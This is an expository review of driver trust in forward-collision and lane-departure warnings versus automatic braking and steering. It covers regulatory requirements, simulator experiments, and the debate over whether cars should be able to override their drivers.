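# Driver trust in warning systems and in systems that brake or steer by themselves

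## Warning systems, intervening systems and what trust in them means

Advanced driver assistance systems are sensors and software that help a person drive a car. Warning systems detect a danger and alert the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration in the steering wheel, but leave the response to the driver. Intervening systems brake or steer by themselves. Early systems for frontal crashes and lane drifts could only alert the driver, as Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) recount in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. Virtually every new passenger vehicle in the United States can now also brake by itself, and lane systems that steer have become more common. Their study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

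Trust affects whether warning systems and intervening systems prevent crashes, because drivers who distrust them may ignore warnings or turn off automatic braking. Too much trust can also cause harm if a driver stops watching the road because the car seems to be handling it. AI systems can similarly be divided into those that advise a person and those that act for the person, so driving, with its long record of experiments and crash statistics, may be a precedent for studying trust in AI.

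### A near-crash and a lane drift

Take a car travelling at 60 km/h, about 17 metres a second, toward a stationary queue while its driver looks at a phone. The car's sensors measure the distance to the queue and the speed at which the gap is closing. Dividing the first by the second gives the time to collision: the seconds until impact if speeds stay as they are. At 83 metres it is five seconds. (Time headway is a different measure, the seconds between one car and the next passing the same point. Two cars at equal speed, one second apart, have a short headway but no time to collision, because the gap is not shrinking.)

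The driver first notices the forward collision warning, an alert that the car is about to hit something ahead. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), a set of approval rules for cars and vans, requires this warning at least 0.8 seconds before the car brakes by itself. If the system cannot anticipate the collision that early, it must warn the driver as soon as it detects the collision.

Automatic emergency braking applies the car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. The UN rule requires a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, somewhat more than half of what a dry road allows. Under the original 2020 text, a passenger car that closes on a stationary one at 60 km/h may still hit it at 35 km/h. Slowing that much at the minimum rate takes about 18 metres, so the braking could start as late as 1.1 seconds before the predicted impact, and the warning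 as late as 1.9 seconds before it. Until the end, the driver can cancel the braking by a deliberate act such as steering or flooring the accelerator. Engineers call an intervention of this kind soft protection, and one that the driver cannot override hard protection.

The American rule is stricter. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the car to warn, then brake, and to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in every prescribed test. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issued the standard, proposed moving that date to 2031. Current systems do not yet avoid contact consistently at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking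 Mandate by Two Years*.

Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car is leaving its lane without a turn signal. In most of the brands that Cox and colleagues observed, the steering wheel vibrates; Hyundai and Kia mainly use a sound. Lane departure prevention turns the car back into its lane with a brief steering input or light braking on one side. The correction is small, and the driver still has to steer afterwards. European Union law makes a similar distinction between a lane departure warning system, which warns of a drift, and an emergency lane-keeping system, which helps the driver keep a safe position, at least when the car is leaving its lane and a collision might be imminent.

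In this example, the system can infer intent only from the turn signal, so a driver who deliberately changes lanes without signalling gets an alert. This is an unnecessary alarm, a warning about a real situation that the driver does not judge dangerous. A false alarm is a warning for which the driver can identify no threat. A false intervention occurs when the car brakes or steers without need. The American standard includes a test for one cause of false interventions, the steel plates that road crews lay over trenches, and a car fails if it brakes hard for the plate.

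### Why the two are hard to study apart

The near-crash involved both a warning and an intervention, and new cars normally combine the two. The American standard defines the forward collision warning as a signal that the automatic braking system provides. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which introduced the standard, describes automatic emergency braking as a combination of three functions, which warn the driver, brake if the driver does not respond, and add force if the driver brakes too gently.

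Automatic braking became nearly universal on new American cars before the law required it. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their American cars, vans and pickups, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The promise also covered the timing of the warning. New cars that warn of a frontal crash but cannot brake for it are now rare in the United States.

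When cars have both warnings and automatic braking, researchers have difficulty separating their effects. If these cars crash less, the reason could be the warning, the braking, or a mixture that varies from one crash to the next. Older cars that only warn offer a comparison, but they may also have older sensors and different owners. Surveys can also combine the two kinds of system. Klingegård and Larsson's *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA* reports an online survey that 1,822 Swedish drivers completed in 2021, in which one item was forward collision warning "with or without" automatic braking.

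Some cars let the driver use warnings and interventions separately. Cox and colleagues found newer Hyundai and Kia models with a warning-only setting for frontal crashes, and Ford, Mazda and Volvo models that can steer back into the lane without warning first. But drivers choose these settings themselves, and those who turn off automatic braking but keep the warning may well drive differently from those who keep both.

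Even within a single event, it can be hard to distinguish a driver's response to the warning from their response to the automatic braking. In the American tests that simulate a driver's response, the brake pedal is pressed about one second after the warning starts. If a car gave only the UN minimum of 0.8 seconds' warning before braking, a driver that quick would press the pedal after the car had begun to brake, and it would be unclear which of the two had prompted the response. Manufacturers are free to warn earlier, which would make this easier to determine. Otherwise, the two responses are best separated in experiments where the researcher decides what the car can do.

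### Brief interventions and continuous assistance

Emergency braking and lane departure prevention act only for a moment, while continuous assistance works throughout a drive under the driver's supervision. Continuous assistance consists of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane centering, which continuously steers the car along the middle of its lane. Klingegård and Larsson sort assistance into systems that inform, warn or act. Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control both belong to the last group, though Klingegård and Larsson note that people often call the continuous ones "comfort" systems.

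The name "lane keeping assistance" is used for different kinds of system. Klingegård and Larsson use it for one that helps continuously, while SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists it among momentary interventions.

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which are widely used in discussions of self-driving cars. The levels do not separate systems that warn from systems that intervene. The taxonomy covers systems that perform part or all of the driving "on a sustained basis". It excludes emergency braking because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role, and warnings because they automate nothing. Both therefore fall into Level 0. A chart that SAE (2022) published for general readers describes Level 0 features as "warnings and momentary assistance" and lists automatic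 emergency braking beside lane departure warning. SAE's *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (2023) also assigns both to Level 0.

Warning systems and automatic emergency braking share a level on the scale, while adaptive cruise control, which usually brakes much more gently, is one level higher. The scale classifies systems by who is doing the driving over a stretch of road. It does not cover whether the car ever overrules its driver, which may matter more for trust.

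### Trust, compliance and reliance

Trust here means the driver's belief that the system will do what it is meant to do. Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense is different from behavior, since a driver may trust a system but never need it, or distrust it but obey it anyway because braking takes so little effort.

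Researchers describe the behavior with two terms from Joachim Meyer, compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding to a warning as intended when it sounds, for example by braking at a beep. Reliance is taking the system's silence as a sign that there is no danger, as when a driver fiddles with the radio because nothing has beeped. In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer found signs that the two are separate dimensions of trust in warning systems. Meyer later based a general analysis on them in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

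A driver can have good reason to trust a warning system's silence but not its alarms, or the reverse. If a system beeps at every parked car, its driver has little reason to brake at the next beep, yet its silence may still be excellent evidence that the road is clear. The driver has more reason to distrust silence from a system that seldom beeps and misses half the hazards. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* describes an experiment designed to test how far drivers and other operators keep their responses to alarms and to silence separate.

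When a car can act by itself, reliance also includes leaving a task to the system. Inagaki (2011) extended the term in this way in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* and distinguished overtrust from overreliance, which people often use as synonyms. Overtrust is the mistaken judgment that a system is more trustworthy than it is, and overreliance is a mistaken action that follows from that judgment. A driver who believes that adaptive cruise control will handle any traffic overtrusts it, and starts to overrely on it when they look away.

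Overtrust need not lead to overreliance, and Inagaki thought that with emergency braking it mostly would not. Inagaki compared it with adaptive cruise control, which drivers see work every day. Relying on cruise control lets them rest their legs and give more attention to finding the way, and they usually have time to step in when it makes a mistake. Emergency braking is rare and over within seconds, so drivers hardly ever see it work, cannot do anything useful with the seconds it saves, and have no time to correct it. They therefore have little reason to risk their lives by relying on it.

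This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it overlooks that drivers can benefit from relying on emergency braking even when the system never brakes. A driver who reads messages for half an hour because they expect the car to stop if it must benefits throughout the trip. Japanese regulators had a similar worry. Inagaki reports that fear of overreliance lay behind the decision to design Japan's early systems to soften collisions rather than avoid them.

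Behavioral adaptation is any change in driving that follows the introduction of a system and that its designers did not intend. Risk compensation is one form of it, in which drivers offset a safety gain by taking more risk.

Trust therefore matters at different times for the two kinds of system. With a warning, the driver still decides what to do, as Inagaki stresses, and trust affects whether the driver responds in the second or two that remain. A driver may also be too distracted to respond, however much they trust the warning. With an intervention, trust matters beforehand, because it affects whether the driver leaves the system on and keeps watching the road. During the event it hardly matters unless the driver tries to override the system, because the car brakes even if the driver does nothing.

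### How researchers measure trust, and why the measures disagree

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published a widely used one in 2000 that measures both trust in automation and distrust of it. A newer scale by Eric Chancey and colleagues has separate questions about how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers intended. Other researchers observe how quickly drivers brake after a warning, where they look, where they keep their hands, and whether they leave the system on. A system's activation rate is the share of equipped vehicles in which it is found switched on.

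Drivers' reported trust can differ from the trust their behavior suggests. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) analyzed 25 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through eight near-collisions. The car behaved identically for everyone, but one group was told to supervise it and the other only to be ready to take over. The groups' questionnaire scores did not differ reliably on either scale. But the supervising group had a higher grip, which counts as less trust, averaging 3.60 on a five-point scale compared with 2.45 for the other group.

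The study takes this as a sign that questionnaires miss something, perhaps because drivers fill them in after the feeling has faded. That may be right, but the supervising group had also been told to keep their hands on the wheel, so their grip could simply show that they followed instructions. With 25 people, a real difference in the questionnaire scores could also easily go undetected. Among drivers who only had to be ready, those who reported less distrust held the wheel higher. This was the only significant correlation between grip and questionnaire, and it was the opposite of what one would expect. It seems safer to conclude that hand position and questionnaires measure different things than that either one measures trust properly.

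Response times have a similar weakness. A driver may brake quickly because they believe the warning, or because it made them look up and see the brake lights ahead, as any loud noise might have done.

On and off settings in real cars can be strong evidence of trust, but only when drivers choose them, and often they have no choice. Under both the UN rule and the American standard, emergency braking comes back on each time the car starts, with a narrow American exception for off-road driving. The American standard also forbids an ordinary off switch. Cox and colleagues wanted settings that stay where the driver leaves them, and only 293 of the 2,384 vehicles in their sample yielded usable settings for front crash prevention. Even when a system is on, the driver may not want or trust it, since some drivers don't know whether their car has it. In Klingegård and Larsson's survey, 11% of drivers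 did not know whether their car had automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists.

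## How a warning becomes a driver's response

A forward collision warning prevents a crash only if several steps happen in order. The car's sensors detect the danger, the time to collision falls below a threshold, and the alert sounds. The driver then has to notice it, look at the road, judge that the danger is real, and brake or steer. If any step fails, the warning is useless, and a delay at one step leaves less time for the later ones. Trust matters mostly when the driver judges whether the danger is real.

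### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) toward a stopped vehicle, and its driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared, near the limit on a dry road. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 625/16, or 39 metres. At 25 metres a second the car would cover that distance in 1.56 seconds, so the driver has to start braking while the time to collision is at least 1.56 seconds.

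Drivers need time to notice an alert, look, judge the situation and move a foot to the brake. If this takes 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 25 m/s covers another 37.5 metres before it starts to brake. With braking at 8 m/s², the warning has to come about 3.06 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. In general, the warning time a driver needs is the reaction time plus the speed divided by twice the deceleration.

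This timing leaves little margin. A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond to the same warning hits the stopped vehicle at about 14 metres a second, or 51 km/h. On a wet road that allows only half the deceleration, even the quicker driver would need the warning at 4.6 seconds.

Automatic emergency braking does not have to allow for the driver's 1.5-second reaction time, so in this example it could wait until about 1.56 seconds before impact (slightly earlier in practice, because brakes take a moment to build up force). By then a collision is much more certain. Three seconds before impact, the vehicle ahead may still move off or turn, or the driver may have seen it and be about to change lanes. A warning system therefore has to sound in more situations that would have resolved without it, and such alerts can weaken drivers' response to later ones. If the carmaker delays the warning to avoid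 them, drivers who need it get too little time to react. The UN rule normally requires 0.8 seconds between warning and automatic braking, which is only about half the reaction time assumed here.

Engineers use much the same arithmetic to set real thresholds. Lee, McGehee and colleagues tested one such formula in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (2002). For a stopped vehicle, it adds the braking distance, the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds and a margin of 2 metres. The two warnings they compared differed only in the driver's assumed braking, which was 0.40 g for the early warning and 0.75 g for the late one (1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared). For the car in the example, the early warning would come at about 4.8 seconds and the late one at about 3.3.

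### From the sensor to the driver's eyes

Sometimes the system warns the driver late or not at all. Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems*, found that cars gave fewer and later warnings when approaching nonpassenger vehicles than when approaching a dummy test car. They single out motorcycles and medium or large trucks, which drivers commonly hit in fatal rear-end crashes. A driver who has learned to rely on the alert when approaching cars may get a late one, or none, when approaching a truck.

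Making a warning tone louder seems to help surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues played their tone at its usual volume, 10 decibels quieter and 10 decibels louder, and found no systematic effect on how drivers responded. Drivers who heard the quietest tone, which was nominally below the simulated road noise, lifted their foot from the accelerator soonest, but this was probably chance. Lee and colleagues still caution that background noise must not drown out the tone. Once a driver has heard it, though, extra urgency does not appear to make them brake faster or harder.

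It matters where an alert directs the driver's eyes. In research on trucks and coaches, NHTSA found signs that a visual alert on the instrument panel can draw the driver's first glance to the panel instead of the road. It suggested using sound as the main alert and the panel only to add information. At the parts supplier Delphi, Smith, Bakowski and Witt (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology*, tried quick red flashes meant to draw the driver's gaze toward the middle of the road, with nothing displayed afterward. Drivers released the accelerator almost half a second sooner with the flashes than with an icon projected in their forward view. But the two displays led to similar numbers of crashes, with 5 in 19 events for the flashes and 6 in 19 for the icon, compared with 12 in 20 with neither. Half the drivers in each group also heard a sound.

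Even an alert that gets the driver to look up can come too late. NHTSA tested several kinds of alert on a test track, warning distracted drivers 2.1 seconds before collision. Alerts that tugged on the seat belt worked best, but drivers still crashed in 53.1% of the 32 trials with them.

### Which part of the response gets faster

Lee and colleagues' main experiment shows which part of a driver's response a warning shortens. They put 120 drivers, aged 25 to 55, in a motion simulator at the University of Iowa and told them they were there to judge its realism. Now and then a voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapid series of numbers. In the critical events, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake hard. Oncoming or adjacent traffic discouraged drivers from steering around it. Each driver had two of these events,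 one at 35 mph and one at 55 mph.

| Lee and colleagues, distracted drivers | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average collision speed (zero if avoided) | 0.88 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 4.74 m/s |
| Car ahead brakes to accelerator release | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| First brake press to hardest braking | 1.91 s | 1.74 s | 1.42 s |

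The early warning made drivers release the accelerator almost 0.9 seconds sooner. It had no reliable effect on how quickly they moved their foot to the brake or how hard they braked. They took longer to reach full braking, presumably because they had more time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the warning works only by returning the driver's attention to the road, after which drivers brake according to what they see.

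The late warning is more puzzling because it halved the collision rate, yet on average drivers who received it released the accelerator only slightly sooner than those with no warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. The average probably hides the warning's effect on the slowest drivers. Lee and colleagues sorted the events by the pattern of the driver's response. In the worst group, drivers took about 3 seconds to release the accelerator and crashed 85% of the time. They put 24 of the 77 events without a warning in this group, compared with 7 of 80 with a late warning and 3 of 79 with an early one. The late warning seems to have mainly helped drivers who were not already about to look up.

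Lee and colleagues also infer that some drivers did not comply with warnings. Of the 88 events in the two least successful groups, 46 involved a warning, and every warning in the experiment was correct. The researchers suggest that these drivers either did not understand the warning or did not trust it.

The timing suggests that in most of these 46 events, drivers were reacting normally to a warning that left too little time, rather than deciding to ignore it. Thirty-six of the events involved the late warning, which came on average 1.34 seconds after the car ahead began to brake. In the larger of the two groups, drivers released the accelerator about 2.3 seconds after that braking began, or roughly a second after a typical late warning. Distrust may explain some of the rest, but the experiment did not measure it.

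It is less clear whether warnings help drivers who are watching the road. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the counting task and found that an early warning cut collisions from 14.2% to 0.7%. But each group had only ten drivers, who faced two events each, so the difference is about three crashes.

Smith and colleagues found that a warning of flashes and a tone had almost no benefit for attentive drivers, who crashed in 3 of 20 events with the warning and 3 of 19 without it. Distracted drivers crashed in 3 of 17 events with the warning and 15 of 20 without it. Attentive drivers also had almost nothing to gain from a warning about lane drifts. When a simulated gust pushed the car sideways, those without a warning corrected it in 0.67 seconds on average, and many did not realize that anything had happened. Both experiments are small, but a warning would more plausibly help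 someone who is looking away.

### The first warning a driver hears

Most of these experiments are weakened because a driver who has just had one simulated near-crash expects another. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the collision rate fell from 38.3% in the first event to 12.5% in the second. Smith and colleagues had earlier found that drivers without a distracting task responded 1.32 seconds sooner the second time, a bigger gain than Lee and colleagues got from their early warning.

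In *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, Ljung Aust, Engström and Viström (2013) compared drivers with and without a forward collision warning as the same emergency recurred in a moving simulator. The warning had no effect the first time but a strong effect when the emergency recurred.

Their explanation is that drivers at first respond to the scene itself, so that they brake once they see the gap closing. After one experience they start to respond directly to the sound, before they have taken in the scene. A related report by Ljung Aust, Engström and colleagues, *Effects of forward collision warning, initial time headway and repeated scenario exposure*, puts it similarly: drivers who do not know the warning seem to respond only to the scene, but a single exposure is enough to teach them. (The report probably describes the same experiment,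 so it should not count as a second confirmation.)

Other results suggest that a warning can help a new owner even in their first emergency. In the milder of Lee and colleagues' two scenarios, drivers collided in 46.0% of first events without a warning and 3.1% with an early one. Smith and colleagues, who gave each driver only one type of warning because first and later responses differ so much, also found large benefits for distracted drivers.

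Two differences may account for the conflict. Lee and colleagues' early warning sounded about a tenth of a second after the car ahead began to brake in that scenario, long before most drivers would have noticed anything. Ljung Aust and colleagues expect a warning to have little effect if it comes late and the driver can easily see the danger coming. Lee and colleagues' drivers also heard three warnings but went through only two test events, so they had probably heard the sound during practice.

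Ljung Aust (2012), in *Improving the Evaluation Process for Active Safety Functions*, likewise cautions that warnings may still have an effect in real traffic despite the null result. Unlike both groups, drivers in real traffic may hear the alert many times before their first emergency, and what they learn from it depends on how often there was any danger when it sounded.

### Timing and trust

Drivers trust early warnings more than late ones, even when the early ones are unlikely to help. Abe and Richardson (2005), in *The influence of alarm timing on braking response and driver trust*, had drivers follow a car at 30 mph with early alarms, late alarms or no alarms. When the car ahead braked hard, drivers braked more promptly and consistently with early alarms than with late ones. When it slowed gently, early alarms were unlikely to improve their driving. Drivers trusted the early alarms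 more in both cases.

*Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) describes a simulator study at 40, 60 and 70 mph, in which the promptness of the alarm affected trust more than any improvement in braking did. Drivers expected to hear the alarm before they began to brake. If it came afterwards, they considered it late and their trust fell substantially.

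Warning late can avoid unnecessary alarms, but an attentive driver will often brake before the alarm and conclude that the system is slow, even though the same alarm might have saved them if they had been looking at their phone. Drivers form their opinion of the system mostly while they are paying attention, when it helps them least. Late alarms may also do some direct harm. *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005) found that late alarms could delay braking when drivers were following at a long headway. Drivers may have been waiting for the alarm.

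Early alarms also have a drawback. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) examined false and missing alarms. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false alarm, and they braked late in critical situations when the alarm did not sound. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm and were unaffected by a missing one. Early alarms thus seem to increase both compliance and reliance, so a carmaker that uses them to get drivers to respond may also teach drivers to depend on them.

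Honda engineers have tried to avoid choosing between an early and a late warning by using a signal that grows stronger as the risk rises. In *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver's Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues tested four such signals on 17 drivers in a simulator: a red panel that brightened, road noise that grew louder, a seat belt that tightened and a seat that vibrated faster. The signals began about 4 seconds before a predicted collision, by a measure that allows for the car in front braking. The researchers compared them with an ordinary flashing warning that began at a time to collision of 1.8 seconds. With the new signals, distracted drivers began braking 0.67 to 1.33 seconds sooner and were 4 to 10 metres farther from the car ahead at the closest point.

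Some of that gain must come from starting earlier, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of a gradual signal. Each driver also repeated the emergency five times with every signal, so by the end they knew what to expect. In a second scenario, where the car ahead slowed only gently, none of the signals balanced safety and acceptance well. A gradual signal may make early warnings more bearable, but drivers still seem to mind them when there is little danger.

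### Drivers who cannot respond

Better timing and more trust don't help a driver who is unable to act. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) reports that researchers studied 631 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated.

The underlying study, *Prevalence of driver physical factors leading to unintentional lane departure crashes*, describes this group as "sleeping or otherwise incapacitated". Its cases come from a national survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007 that were serious enough that an ambulance or other medical help was sent. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it left out the hours when most people are normally asleep. This group's share of crashes over the whole day could well be higher.

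However, a warning could still have worked for some of these drivers, because a vibrating steering wheel might wake someone who has dozed off, though not someone who has passed out. IIHS's *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving* compares lane departure warning to a rumble strip, the grooved edge of a road that makes the tires roar, and notes that it can jolt a driver awake. The 34% is therefore better read as a rough upper estimate of the share of drivers in these crashes who were too incapacitated to respond to a warning. But a driver who wakes up as the car leaves the road also needs time to work out what is happening, and may have less than the 1.5 seconds the formula allows for an alert driver.

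Lane departure prevention can steer the car back while the driver is still asleep. But according to the study of the 631 crashes, incapacitated drivers would be unlikely to regain full control even if a system prevented the initial drift. The car would probably drift again unless it kept steering or stopped itself.

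## What happens when the car acts instead of warning

A car that brakes or steers by itself can help a driver who is asleep, looks up too late or ignores the alert. But the driver gives up some control of the car, even if only for a second or two. How much depends on whether the car or the driver starts the action, and whether the driver can stop it.

### Who starts the action and who can stop it

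A warning leaves the driver in charge, because the car does nothing unless the driver acts. When a car brakes by itself, authority passes from the driver to the system, triggered by the system's own assessment of the traffic. Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, calls this a machine-initiated transfer. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control also hands over a task, but chooses when to do it.

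The SAE levels put both warnings and emergency braking at Level 0. An older ten-step scale by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan separates them. Inagaki and Itoh (2006) apply that scale to cars in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*. They place a warning at level 4, where the computer suggests an action. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

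In 1997, Inagaki and colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer tells the human what it is about to do and then immediately does it. They wanted it for emergencies that leave no time for a veto but where acting without notice would startle the person. From level 6 upward, the human may no longer be in command.

A driver who disagrees with the car can override soft protection but not hard protection. Inagaki and Itoh give the example of a driver who wants to pass a slow vehicle. The driver sees a fast car go by in the next lane and starts to steer out behind it, without noticing another car coming up. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes heavier, but the driver can still turn it. Under hard protection, the wheel hardly turns at all or, in some designs, turns while the tires stay pointed along the lane.

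The same distinction exists in braking, but a driver has to do more to override the car. Automatic emergency braking under the UN rule is soft protection, since flooring the accelerator or steering away cancels it. A driver who has just noticed a stopped car is unlikely to floor the accelerator. A driver changing lanes, however, is already turning the wheel and can override soft protection just by turning it a little harder. Soft protection should therefore work almost as well as hard protection in emergency braking, but less well in steering.

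The kind of mistake also matters. Inagaki distinguishes drivers who fail to act when they should from drivers who do something they shouldn't. Automatic braking usually supplies a missing action, while steering protection blocks an action the driver has chosen. Inagaki (2008) writes in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* that nobody seriously objects to a machine that acts when a human cannot, but that a machine that prevents people from doing what they want is controversial.

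### The case for letting the machine take over

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the case with probabilities. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A warning prevents the crash only if the system recognizes the danger (with probability *d*) and recognizes that the driver is not braking (*n*), and the driver then responds in time (*r*). If the system's two judgments fail independently of each other, the chance of preventing the crash is:

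- with a warning, *d* × *n* × *r*
- with automatic braking, *d* × *n*

Since *r* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these crashes as the warning does. With made-up values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.8 for *r*, the warning would prevent 74% of them and automatic braking would prevent 93%.

A lane change works similarly. The system has to detect that the driver is about to move over and that the next lane is not clear, and hard protection then prevents the crash. A warning or soft protection works only if the driver also gives up the maneuver, which adds a factor to the equation for each. The equations don't show whether a stiffer steering wheel or a beep is more likely to make drivers give up, so that has to be tested in experiments.

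With the same sensors, a system makes mistakes equally often whether it warns or acts. A needless warning is annoying, but needless braking can get the car hit from behind, and hard protection can prevent a safe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that steering protection can be less annoying than a warning when the system tries to infer a lane change in advance, for example from glances at the side mirror. The system will sometimes be wrong. If it then silently stiffens the wheel, a driver who doesn't intend to turn it may never notice, but they would certainly notice a beep.

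Automatic action can also come later, when a collision is more certain. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse, who observed in 1988 that when people most need an aid, they have the least attention to spare for dealing with it.

The equations may overstate the benefit of automatic action, because their conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions. They assume that automatic braking always prevents the crash, though under the UN rule it may only make the collision less severe. They also start from moments when the driver has already failed to brake, and they hold the frequency of those moments fixed. Such moments will become more common if drivers watch the road less because the car can brake for them.

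Inagaki and Sheridan also do not weigh the extra crashes that automatic braking prevents against the extra harm from its mistakes. Suppose drivers meet 10,000 harmless situations for every dangerous one, and the system misjudges one harmless situation in 10,000. With the values above, automatic braking would prevent 0.19 more crashes per dangerous situation than a warning would, but it would also brake needlessly about once, or roughly five times for each additional crash prevented. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often needless braking hurts someone. Inagaki and Sheridan call machine-initiated action "indispensable" for safety, but that depends on numbers their model does not specify.

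### The case for the driver's final authority

The opposing principle comes largely from aviation, where it is known as human-centered automation. Its proponents argue that people must have command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Charles Billings, who set out the principle for aircraft, added a practical reason. In a 1997 book that Inagaki quotes, he wrote that the user almost always "has more knowledge of the world state" than the machine.

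Article 13.1 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan, who cite the text as amended in 2006, conclude that a system that analyzes the situation and acts by itself is not allowed if the human must always be in control. An amendment that took effect in 2016 removed much of this conflict. Under it, a system that influences driving is compatible with the driver's duty if it meets international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Soft protection qualifies because the driver can override it, but hard protection needs a technical rule that allows it.

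Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which government, industry and universities have run since 1991, adopted guidelines close to Billings's principle. The guidelines require that a system act in line with the driver's intent and that the driver be able to override it. Hard protection against a lane change violates both requirements. Inagaki thinks even ordinary emergency braking goes beyond human-centered automation, because the driver never asked for it.

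In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (2018) accepts that hard protection, which the driver cannot override, is effective if the machine's judgment is guaranteed never to be wrong. But an example in the essay shows why an override can be worth having. A tanker full of gasoline brakes suddenly just ahead, and the driver cannot stop in time. Swerving into the next lane may be the best choice left, even with another car approaching there, but hard protection would block it. The system would correctly judge the lane change to be dangerous, but it should not prevent it, because its comparison wrongly treats staying in the lane as safe.

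Inagaki reasonably replies to Billings that car drivers are not airline pilots. Most get no further training once they have a license, their abilities decline with age, and their condition can change from hour to hour. The machine's knowledge of the road also improves over time. This weakens the claim that the human usually knows better, but it doesn't address the tanker case, where even a mediocre driver may know something that the system does not take into account.

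Inagaki proposes a design that keeps warnings as the second of three steps. The car first helps the driver perceive the situation, then warns if the driver's behavior does not fit the traffic, and acts only if the mismatch continues or too little time remains. The dispute is therefore mostly about the final step, and about whether the car may overrule someone who is steering on purpose. Hard protection can cause what human-factors researchers call an automation surprise, in which the machine does something the person did not expect or does not understand. Soft protection avoids some of these surprises, but it lets a driver who misjudges the situation cancel a correct intervention.

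### A warning compared with an intervention

Few experiments have given the same drivers both a warning and an intervention. Inagaki and Itoh (2006) did so in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, with ten students aged 21 to 24, eight of them men, in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h in the left lane of an expressway with two lanes in each direction. To make the students less aware of the traffic, a voice gave them a simple sum to solve aloud every three seconds.

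A display announced each lane closure about 450 metres in advance. In one scenario, the students' own lane closed four times and they had to move over. Twice, a faster vehicle was in their blind spot as they were about to change lanes. In another scenario, the passing lane closed four times, and twice a fast car cut in ahead of the students and braked hard because the vehicle in front of it was slower.

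Each student drove without help, with an auditory warning, and with an intervention. During lane changes, the intervention was hard protection, which steered against the driver's input to keep the car in its lane. When another car cut in, the intervention was automatic braking.

| Inagaki and Itoh, crashes among 10 drivers | No help | Warning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the blind spot, case 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 (steering) |
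| Vehicle in the blind spot, case 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 (steering) |
| Another car cuts in, case 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 (braking) |
| Another car cuts in, case 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 (braking) |

In the blind-spot cases, both kinds of help prevented most of the crashes. Drivers crashed once in 20 attempts with the warning and three times with the steering intervention, a difference that could easily be chance. The result still fits poorly with the equations, in which hard protection can never do worse than a warning. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain the three crashes. The students rated the two systems about equally effective on a ten-point scale but were significantly more accepting of the warning.

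The results were different when another car cut in. Automatic braking prevented every crash and was the only form of help that did significantly better than no help. The students' ratings of the warning and the braking did not differ significantly for effectiveness or acceptance, but with only ten people, this is weak evidence that they liked both equally.

All the students drove without help first, so some of the improvement over that drive may come from practice, which made a large difference in Lee and colleagues' simulator experiment. The comparison between warning and intervention is fairer because half the students got the warning first and the other half got the intervention first.

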